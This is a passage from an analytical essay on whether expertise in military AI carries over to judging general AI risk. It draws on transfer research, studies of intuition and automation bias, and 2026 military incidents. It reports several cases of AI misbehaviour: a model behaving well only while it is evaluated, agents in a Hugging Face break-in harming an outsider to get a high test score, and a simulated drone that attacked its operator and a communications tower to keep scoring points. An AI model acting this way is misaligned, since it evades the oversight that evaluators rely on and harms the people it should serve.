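Listeners may also be outside their field when they judge which expert to trust. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes judge between experts by indirect signs, such as track records and conflicts of interest. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* replies that applying those signs also takes expertise. A novice may distrust one expert because of money without being able to tell whether the other expert's interests are less compromising. Anyone who discounts Luckey because he sells weapons, but trusts Hubinger,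 whose employer sells AI models, has made this comparison between their interests.

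## How far skill carries from one field to another

Ballantyne expects many experts who stray outside their field to say that their skills carry over to the new one. Psychologists call this transfer and have been testing it for more than a century. Near transfer happens between similar settings, as when a driver gets used to a different model of car. Far transfer would be between very different ones, as when somebody studies Latin hoping to get better at mathematics. A general or weapons maker who uses experience with military AI to judge the risk of human extinction is counting on transfer, and much of it would have to be far.

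### Guessing the size of paper shapes

Around 1900, many educators believed that hard study in one subject strengthened the mind for all the others. Thorndike and Woodworth tested that belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), using a task so simple that transfer should have been easy. Participants estimated the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes, with only a card of three reference squares to help. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. When they had improved, they took the original test again.

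Practice made the six participants better at judging the area of rectangles. By the end, their average errors on rectangles in the relevant range were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. On other shapes of the same sizes, their average errors were still between 5 and 21, and two of the six had got worse. One of those two was out by about 4 on the practice rectangles but by 20 on the other shapes, up from 17 before practice. The participant who improved most on the other shapes went from 28 to about 5. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this improvement to a habit of allowing for a constant bias in one's own guesses, which helps with a circle as much as with a rectangle.

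Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably carries over from one task to another only where the two share "identical elements", such as a mental standard of size or a way of correcting errors. In a follow-up article the same year, they described a man who practised judging lines of half an inch to an inch and a half until his total error fell to 22 per cent of its original level. Over the same period, his total error on lines of 6 to 12 inches rose from 7.5 inches to 11.

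Another participant began with almost no idea how big a square centimetre was, and her guesses for four small shapes were out by 22.7 square centimetres on average. After she looked at some reference squares for two minutes, her average error fell to 8.8. Another 28 rounds of practice on rectangles reduced it only to 6. A little information about what she had to judge improved her guesses more than long practice on something similar. A defence official who wants to judge the risk of losing control of AI might gain more from a week studying alignment research than from another year of buying drones.

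These experiments were small and had no comparison group, and Thorndike and Woodworth themselves called them preliminary. But the idea of identical elements has lasted because a listener can use it to decide what to look for. A way of finding a system's mistakes that two jobs share could be an identical element, but the word "AI" in both job descriptions is not.

### What a chess master remembers

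Psychologists used chess to study the same problem in people with years of practice. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed three players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, a master placed about 16 correctly, a strong amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

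So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he had learned to see familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", as single units. Someone who can hold only about five items in mind will remember far more of the board if each item is a group of four or five pieces. Random boards break up most of these groups, so the master loses much of his advantage.

That result came from only three players, and later research qualified it. In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) collected studies of chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled scrambled material from their own field better than less skilled people did in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and adjusting for unpublished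 studies reduced it to 0.29. Sala and Gobet think that a few familiar patterns survive the scrambling by chance, and that experts spot them because they know so many.

A defence expert who looks at general AI risk will probably recognise some of the patterns, such as a supplier's overconfident promise or an operator who trusts a screen too much, and may see them faster than a layperson would. But recognising a few patterns can also make the expert overestimate how well they understand the risk as a whole.

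### Does demanding work sharpen the mind in general?

Defence figures sometimes argue that years of serious responsibility have made them sound judges of danger in general. Psychologists have looked for similarly broad effects from chess, music and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but this may be because clever people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, therefore combined experiments in which researchers taught children and young adolescents chess or music, or trained their working memory. Chess instruction appeared to improve cognitive and school results by 0.34 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average child above roughly 63 per cent of the untaught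 group. The apparent gains were 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training.

The gains were smaller in better experiments. A child who gets music lessons may do better on a test because the lessons are new and exciting, or because everyone expects them to help, so careful researchers give the comparison group another activity. Music lessons produced a gain of 0.25 in studies where the comparison group did nothing special, but only 0.03 in studies where it had another activity. For working-memory training, the gains were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one of the chess studies had this stronger design, and its effect was 0.10.

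Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled 14 earlier analyses covering 21,968 participants, including adults and older people, and training that included video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 of a standard deviation before they corrected for publication bias and weak comparison groups, and zero afterwards. They did find near transfer, with people who practised memory tasks improving at other memory tasks.

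Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data on music and argue that Sala and Gobet underestimated far transfer because of choices they made in the analysis. This objection concerns music, so it would not by itself support claims of far transfer from other kinds of training.

A more important limit is that the researchers measured the effects of lessons, games and exercises. A few months of chess lessons for ten-year-olds cannot show how decades in command affect an adult. The experiments also tested whether practice improves general abilities, not whether someone can take a useful idea from one field and apply it in another. They are evidence against the claim that running weapons programmes makes a person better at thinking about everything, but they leave open whether the person learned something specific that also applies to general-purpose AI.

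### When an expert's instinct deserves trust

Experienced people often rely on intuition, a judgement that comes to them before they can explain it. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who were known for opposite views of intuition, spent several years trying to agree on when to trust it. Klein had studied fire commanders who assessed a burning building at a glance and were usually right. Kahneman had spent his career showing how often confident judgements go wrong, beginning in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, until results from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

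Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires two things. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. There are usually warning signs before a burning house collapses, and a fire commander who has attended hundreds of fires has had the chance to learn them. A share trader is in a worse position, because any public sign that a stock was about to rise would already have changed its price.

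An activity can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give warfare and poker as examples, because outcomes in both vary a great deal but good moves reliably improve the odds. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would get typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease himself.

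A professional can be skilled at some tasks in a field and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. A photo interpreter and an intelligence analyst might work in the same military AI office, and a newspaper might describe their jobs the same way, but the evidence for the photo interpreter's professional judgement is stronger.

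Testing a target-recognition program can meet both conditions. The engineer has thousands of images, knows which ones contain a lorry, and finds out within minutes where the program went wrong. Judging whether humanity will lose control of a superintelligent system meets neither, since nobody has seen it happen or fail to happen. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face give some feedback on parts of the problem, but there have been too few to train anybody's instincts, including Hubinger's and Luckey's.

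However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and an expert can also give evidence and reasons that other people can check. Their conditions are a reason to ignore someone's gut feeling about extinction, but not to ignore an argument.

Kahneman and Klein also warn against using confidence as a guide. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is thin, and they cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one. Klein had noticed that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because their errors have direct consequences and they know who the better expert would be. Kahneman was thinking of financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get good feedback on short-term judgements and hardly any on long-term ones. People of both sorts work in military AI.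 Shanahan's guarded endorsement is closer to the habit Klein describes.

### Forecasting away from home

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected tens of thousands of their forecasts over many years. They gave probabilities for outcomes such as whether a government would survive or an economy would grow. Each expert answered questions about their own specialty and about parts of the world outside it, so Tetlock could compare experts with themselves and with each other to see what specialised knowledge added.

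Specialists' forecasts were hardly more accurate than those of well-informed colleagues from other specialties, although both groups beat students who had read only a short briefing. Simple statistical rules, such as expecting recent trends to continue, did better than all three groups. Kahneman and Klein think the specialists did poorly because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

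Specialists in Tetlock's study had little advantage on long-range political questions, which weakens the complaint that a defence figure must be a worse forecaster than an AI safety researcher. But it doesn't show that the defence figure forecasts well. Tetlock's experts were also moving between neighbouring subjects. A specialist on the Soviet Union who forecasts Canadian politics still knows about elections, parties and budgets, whereas someone who moves from drone procurement to training language models has to learn a new technical subject. Tetlock's result applies best to the parts of AI risk that depend on states and markets, such as whether governments will restrain a race.

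People who feel knowledgeable may also fail to notice where their knowledge stops. In experiments published in 2015, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were invented. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge they claimed of the invented terms. A similar pattern held in other subjects, and it persisted when the researchers warned participants that some terms were made up.

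To test whether feeling expert leads people to claim knowledge they don't have, researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt better informed and were more likely to say they knew American towns that the researchers had invented. The participants were not professional experts, and most had nothing to lose by making a false claim. Still, a series of respectful interviews could plausibly affect a defence executive in the same way. The executive may sincerely mistake familiarity with words such as "alignment" for knowledge of the research, and an AI researcher could make the same mistake with "deterrence".

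### What does carry over

Some ways of reasoning carry over from one field to another, although the case against transfer is strong for general mental powers. In the 1980s, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues found that short training in the law of large numbers, the rule that small samples vary more than large ones, improved people's reasoning about everyday problems. In one study, the researchers telephoned statistics students at home for what sounded like a survey about sport, without telling them that it had anything to do with their course. They asked, among other things, why baseball's best newcomer usually does less well in his second year. Students near the end of the course were more likely than those who had just begun it to give a statistical answer, that an exceptional first season is partly due to luck.

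Some fields teach reasoning skills that carry over to new problems better than others do. When Nisbett and others followed graduate students in the United States, those in psychology and medicine got better at statistical reasoning about new problems, while those in chemistry did not. This is probably because psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people, who vary, and chemists usually don't. For the same reason, an officer who has evaluated weapons trials with small samples may have learned something useful about AI evaluations, while a colleague of the same rank who negotiated contracts may not have.

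Forecasting improves with training too. In a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues trained some volunteers for less than an hour in techniques such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Over four years, with new questions each year, these volunteers' forecasts were about 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. Most questions had answers within months, though, so the result is better evidence about forecasting near-term events, such as an arms deal next year, than about forecasting superintelligence.

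Trained people don't always use what they know. In a 1969 study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various experiments. The researchers relied on intuition and got it wrong, breaking rules they knew. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, helps explain why. To use old knowledge in a new setting, a person has to recognise that it is relevant, recall it correctly and apply it, and can fail at any of these steps.

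Experts are better than beginners at recognizing kinds of problems, but mainly within their own subject. The same review cites an experiment in which physicists grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, while beginners grouped them by surface features. Somebody new to AI safety could also be misled by surface features. They might assume that a drone's vision program and a chatbot fail in similar ways because both are called "AI". They might also overlook a bank's precautions against a dishonest employee, which look nothing like AI research but may be more relevant than the drone program to the problem of controlling a system that hides its intentions.

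Some experts cope well with unfamiliar material because they notice what they don't know. The psychologist Sam Wineburg gave documents about Abraham Lincoln's views on race to two historians, only one of whom specialised in the period. The other was confused at first and kept saying so, but compared the documents repeatedly, asked what he would need to know, and reached an interpretation close to the specialist's. The study had only two participants, so it shows only that this can happen. Still, it suggests that listeners can often tell whether an expert is adapting to a new field by whether they ask questions and revise early opinions or arrive with the answer.

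### From a drone test to loss of control

An average for "far transfer" may be misleading if some things transfer and others don't. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci made this objection in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), arguing that researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges" and that a single figure for far transfer is misguided. Gobet and Sala reply that they looked for real differences between types of cognitive training and found none. Both pairs could be right, because Barnett and Ceci were concerned with learning of every kind, not just exercises meant to raise general ability.

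Barnett and Ceci describe transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what a person carries over: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement it brings, and how much the person must remember without help. The other six concern how much the new setting differs from the old in subject matter, place, time, purpose, whether people work alone or with others, and the form the task takes.

Suppose an engineer has spent years testing whether a drone's program recognises military vehicles, and a journalist asks her whether people could lose control of a much more capable general-purpose system. The table compares the two tasks.

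| Dimension | Testing target recognition | Judging loss of control | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill | A procedure for counting misses and false alarms | A principle about what tests can overlook | Far for the procedure, nearer for the principle |
| Kind of improvement | More accurate error rates | A better approach to an open question | Far |
| Demands on memory | Follow a written test plan | Recall a relevant lesson unprompted and see whether it fits | Far |
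| Subject matter | Cameras, camouflage, image recognition | Training of general-purpose models, computer security, institutions | Far, apart from the basics of neural networks |
| Place | Laboratory or test range | Office, hearing room or studio | Far, but perhaps unimportant |
| Time since learning | Learned on the job | Asked now, or years after leaving | Near for a serving engineer, farther for a retired one |
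| Purpose | Decide whether a system is fit to use | Decide whether a system is safe to build or release | Fairly near |
| Company | A team that checks her results | Often alone, before an audience that cannot check | Fairly far |
| Form | Images and error counts | Text, computer code and spoken argument | Fairly far |

The placings are judgements, and Barnett and Ceci's scheme has no formula for combining them. Subject matter probably deserves more weight than physical setting. An engineer whose team also tests language models would be nearer on several rows.

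She can most plausibly carry over a principle about testing. Suppose her program found almost every lorry in desert footage and then missed half of them in snow. She has learned that a good test score holds only for conditions like those in the test. If a company announces that its new model passed every safety evaluation, she has reason to ask which conditions the evaluators left out, and may ask sooner than a layperson would. The principle is one of Thorndike and Woodworth's shared elements, and she doesn't need deep knowledge of language models to ask the question.

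Her error rates do not carry over in the same way. She can say that the program misses 3 per cent of vehicles because she has thousands of images with known answers. Nobody can calculate how often superintelligent systems would escape control, because there is no comparable collection of known cases.

Military AI and general AI risk differ most when the system itself might respond to being tested. A drone's vision program may fail in snow, but it has no plan and does not know it is being tested, so it will not recognise lorries during a trial in order to ignore them afterwards. A sufficiently capable general-purpose system might work out that it was being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ended. Each extra trial of the drone under realistic conditions gives an expert better grounds for trusting it, but if a system can tell a trial from real use, extra trials could increase her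 confidence without making it any better founded.

Experience with military AI can leave an expert either alarmed or reassured about AI risk in general. Someone who has seen dozens of failures and helped to fix every one may expect the next to be fixable too. A colleague who saw the same failures may worry more, because nobody predicted most of them.

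## What military AI work teaches about AI risk, claim by claim

The statement that AI could destroy humanity combines several claims. People who work in military AI have seen plenty of evidence about some of them and almost none about others. An operator may have watched a system fail in fog, but nobody has watched one permanently escape human control. Before giving a speaker's experience any weight, a listener can ask, for each claim, whether that person's work would have shown them anything relevant.

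The table covers eight claims that come up repeatedly in arguments about AI risk from 2025 and 2026. The ratings are judgements about typical military AI jobs, so a particular person may have seen more or less than the ratings suggest.

| Claim | Chance to observe it in military AI work | Who is likely to have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems fail outside test conditions | Good | Engineers and operators |
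| Human supervisors over-trust them | Good | Operators, trainers and accident investigators |
| Competition pushes early deployment | Good for armed forces, indirect for AI companies | Programme directors and procurement officials |
| Machine speed causes escalation | Partial, because fast targeting is common but a war between two equally fast sides has not happened | Commanders and policy scholars |
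| Bad actors misuse AI | Good for hacking and weapons, poor for biology | Intelligence and cyber staff |
| Trained systems acquire unintended aims | Poor before 2024, somewhat better since | Engineers who test general-purpose models |
| AI speeds up AI research | Poor | Few people outside the AI companies |
| Some pathway could kill everyone | None, though specialists can test single steps | Nuclear and biological weapons specialists |

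### Two Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18. The Tornado's crew of two and the Navy pilot died.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly did not get through. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. In the second accident, the software showed ballistic missiles that did not exist. An officer told the crew to make its launchers ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine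 failures, made easier by the organisation's habit of relying on automatic settings.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootings for the US Army, set out his lessons in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Before the war, testers had seen the software misclassify aircraft, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor trained crews to expect it. Automation had also changed the crews' job from controlling the system to watching it. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and stepping in correctly within seconds when it fails. Much of the crews' training was also routine drills. Hawley recommended more demanding tests of the automation, and crews with enough expertise to know when to doubt it.

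These lessons apply beyond air defence. Companies and governments often promise that a human will supervise a powerful AI system, and Hawley's work gives us reason to ask whether that person will have the time, knowledge and alertness to do it. His point about testing also applies, because an AI company could find a fault and release the product anyway. But Patriot could not plan or mislead its crew, so the shootings are a poor guide to how well people would supervise a system that could.

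General-purpose models also make their own kinds of errors. In June 2026, engineers at the institute that designed China's J-20 fighter warned in a technical journal that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, according to MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026). A designer who trusted such a figure might shape a stealth aircraft to evade a radar that doesn't exist. Agreement between Chinese weapons designers and American critics of military chatbots is stronger evidence than agreement between two American contractors, because the designers and critics have different employers and opposing loyalties.

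People in the armed forces also know how often humans make mistakes without AI, which alarmed outsiders tend to leave out. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths. The Western Journal reported that he cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of them to misidentification.

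### Who trusts a machine too much?

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine more than its record justifies. Some familiarity with AI does not necessarily prevent it. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each picture was friendly or hostile. Most participants then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

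People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answer on its advice. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for participants with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect in which beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge overrate it, and people with more knowledge learn when to check. An official who has attended a few supplier briefings may be in the middle group.

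The evidence for this curve is weaker than it looks. The advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake, and the most knowledgeable participants may have been stubborn instead of discerning. The sample also included very few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The statistical model behind the curve explained very little of the variation in who switched.

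In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check each aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Those shares include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

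The cadets also responded to more useful information. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference to them. The comparison group hardly reacted to either the description of testing or the type of adviser.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot establish that. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft and the comparison group 52 per cent. The comparison group did barely better than chance, so its members had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores, as the study did, should remove some of this problem. Timing is another possible explanation, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets also answered the survey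 for a small course bonus, without the pressure an officer faces in combat.

Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, and the public did so in 45 per cent. Those figures probably exaggerate distrust, because they appear to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Still, rejecting correct advice can be deadly. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

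Among the cadets, those who worried about the dangers of AI outnumbered those who did not by 36 percentage points, compared with 16 points among the public. Yet most cadets who took a side rejected the word "sinister", and cadets were less likely than the public to think AI more accurate than people. In this group, greater knowledge of AI went with more concern about it, which counts against the view that only outsiders worry.

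Supervising AI may become harder as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Chatbots add difficulties not found in tasks with aircraft silhouettes. Defense One (2026) described research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". An instructor who has watched operators become less vigilant with a reliable machine has therefore seen an early form of a problem that more capable systems could make worse, but hasn't seen how people would handle advice from a system much more intelligent than they are.

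### A ship and a school

The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how several ordinary failures can combine. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst in US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

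The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. It turned a doubtful answer on an analyst's screen into a document in the format that officers associate with checked intelligence. Any expert in military staff work would recognise that danger, even if they didn't understand how a language model works.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is the opinion of one source who spoke to CNN, and the whole account relies on four anonymous sources, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. There is good evidence that the US nearly boarded the ship, but the evidence that this nearly led to war is thinner, since China might have responded to a boarding with a protest. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Who made the chatbot may not matter much, because a former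 senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the government's internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in an article carried by The Western Journal, that the analyst had used a tool that wasn't designed for targeting. He said the armed forces should train people to know which AI to use for which task. CNN's sources said younger analysts are more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This doesn't contradict the West Point experiment, because that compared young cadets with young civilians, not with older colleagues.

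Biddle makes a good case that the press should give more attention to this near miss. But the incident is evidence about accidents and conflict between states, and it should barely change our estimate of the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system.

Specialists can disagree even about an accident in their own field. After US missiles hit an Iranian primary school in February 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that overreliance on Maven was a major factor, along with outdated intelligence about the site, according to Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*. These accounts may be compatible, since a planner who accepts a program's target without checking it makes a human error that the program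 made easy.

Insiders noticed things about the strike that an AI researcher would probably have missed. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reported that he also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. So the human check was already weakening before language models arrived. Ukrainians who build and use semi-autonomous targeting systems told Military Times that they recognised the likely cause immediately. They get the kind of frequent feedback that Kahneman and Klein say skilled intuition requires, although a quick diagnosis can still be wrong.

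### Rivals in a hurry

Defence officials have seen competition drive the adoption of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give the department's staff leading AI models. Officials told CNN the United States could not afford to fall behind China. They also said there was no single set of guidelines for using the technology, and that its rapid adoption was pressing analysts to work faster.

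China shows signs of similar haste. Reuters (2025) examined papers, tenders and patents on Chinese military uses of AI, including models from the company DeepSeek, and found work on battlefield decision support that mirrored American efforts. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) reports that Chinese experts worry AI could intensify arms races, weaken nuclear deterrence and even lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Chinese specialists follow American work closely, so some of their worries may come from it.

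A programme director can therefore speak from experience about how a rival's progress weakens the case for another six months of testing. The similar claim about AI companies needs evidence of its own, because companies answer to investors and customers, not to a defence ministry, and what they risk by falling behind is losing business. Coxon worked at two AI companies, so he is a better source on that race than most generals.

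Military officials may know more than AI researchers about how hard it is to stop using a system. Until recently, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings. When the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Fortune (2026) reported that the armed forces went on using Claude in the war with Iran. The dispute was about contract terms, not a dangerous model, but an official who has had to replace a tool during a war knows one reason people might be slow to switch off an AI system they had begun to distrust.

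Military experience is more one-sided on whether AI speeds up work. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of Maven, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, though she added that AI was not necessarily the reason. US Central Command says AI has cut some work from days or hours to seconds. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the Iran war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the work that took a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

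The "flash war" that Scharre fears, in which fighting escalates at machine speed, requires two sides whose systems react to each other before people can intervene. Manson told Hendrix that war in which both sides use AI faster than humans can think was not yet happening. A commander from the Iran war knows how AI shortens decision time, but has to rely on exercises, theory and past crises to judge how two forces using AI this way would react to each other. Officials had time to take a second look at the ship because it moved slowly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and two AI systems responding to each other might leave people less time.

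### Misuse from the defender's side

Intelligence officers and weapons designers are used to asking what an enemy will do with a new technology. The US National Security Agency (NSA) played the attacker in a controlled exercise, using Anthropic's Mythos model to probe its own classified networks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*. The staff who ran the exercise have evidence about AI and hacking that few academics could get, though secrecy may stop them from sharing it.

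Experts in military AI may also know how hard it is to keep technology from a determined rival. Reuters found that China's armed forces and their affiliates were still using and seeking Nvidia chips, including types under American export controls, but could not tell whether they had bought those chips before the restrictions. The difficulty of keeping technology from rivals matters for any plan that depends on denying dangerous AI to hostile governments.

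Knowing about one kind of misuse does not qualify someone to judge every other kind. A person who defends networks can judge whether a model finds software flaws faster than a human attacker. But few people in military AI have studied the laboratory skills, materials and microbial behaviour that determine whether a chatbot would help an amateur grow and spread a pathogen. Luckey's warnings about hackers therefore draw more on his work than his warnings about biological weapons do.

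### Aims that a narrow system could not show

An engineer's vehicle-recognition program may learn something she didn't intend. If most of the lorries in its training pictures stood in snow, for example, it might learn to detect snow instead of lorries. But such programs don't make plans, so she could work on them for 20 years without seeing an AI system hide its plans, which is the behaviour that worries alignment researchers.

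That began to change in 2024, when the Maven targeting system began using frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Every US combatant command now uses Maven. Manson said that in the Iran war it combined computer vision with large language models, including Claude. Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Claude and similar tools sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reported that more than 1.3 million defence staff used GenAI.mil within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts.

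The claim that people in military AI know only narrow systems is therefore out of date, and a listener should ask when a speaker did the work. Shanahan retired in 2020, before these models reached Maven. An officer who used Maven in 2026 has worked with models from the same companies that Coxon and Hubinger worry about.

Even that officer mostly sees a model's answers. Researchers test whether training has produced unintended aims by comparing models trained differently, examining their inner workings, or creating situations in which a model could gain by misbehaving. Officers choosing targets do none of this. If a model left an important fact out of a summary, they would struggle to tell whether the cause was ignorance or something more worrying, though ignorance would usually be more likely.

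Military experience is even less relevant to the claim that AI speeds up AI research. If AI systems help to design better systems, which then do the same, progress could become too fast for governments or safety researchers to keep up. People inside the AI companies can see how much of the research AI is doing. A military customer may notice that a new product is much better than the last, but cannot tell how much of the improvement came from AI research assistants, extra computing power or more engineers.

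### "I have seen no sign of a control problem"

Luckey's reassurance in Taipei relied partly on having seen no sign of a problem that people could not control. Many engineers could truthfully say the same, but this is evidence only to the extent that they would have seen a sign if there had been a problem. For example, a mechanic who looks only at the seats of a hundred cars and finds no rust has not learned whether the cars are rusty underneath.

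Somebody who builds drones with narrow AI is looking in the wrong place, because those systems could not show the problem. Even somebody who works with the right systems may need a great many observations. Suppose a model misbehaves at random in one task out of 10,000. The chance that an engineer sees no misbehaviour in *n* tasks is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If something goes wrong in about one of every 10,000 tasks, someone who watches 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would have to watch about 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. At the same rate, the tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil would include thousands of cases, but they would be scattered among more than a million people. Most of those people would see none, and might not recognise one if they did.

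The calculation assumes that the fault appears whether or not anyone is looking, which may not hold for a system that can tell a test from real use. Good behaviour from such a system is less reassuring, but this argument can be misused. If good behaviour never counted because the system might be pretending, no observation could reassure anyone, and nobody could test whether the alarm was justified. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by checking whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. A speaker who cites such a test offers better evidence than one who cites an uneventful career.

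The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was one sign of risk that appeared where a drone maker would not have been looking. Capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps, seriously harmed an outsider in pursuit of a high test score. People could still correct the agents afterwards, so it was not a full loss of control. Luckey spoke two months later. He could have read about the break-in like everyone else, but his own work could not have shown him anything similar.

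Sankar may be right that the break-in, in this case, was a defective product doing what its makers had asked. But people could explain every incident this way until one occurs that they cannot correct, and changing their minds then would be too late to help. Anyone who relies on this explanation should say beforehand what would change their mind. An agent that hid a break-in from its makers, or carried on after they told it to stop, might count. People who see every software fault as a step towards extinction should likewise say which test results would make them less afraid.

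### A drone that attacked nobody

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that scored points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator could forbid a strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for keeping it from scoring points. He said that when the trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

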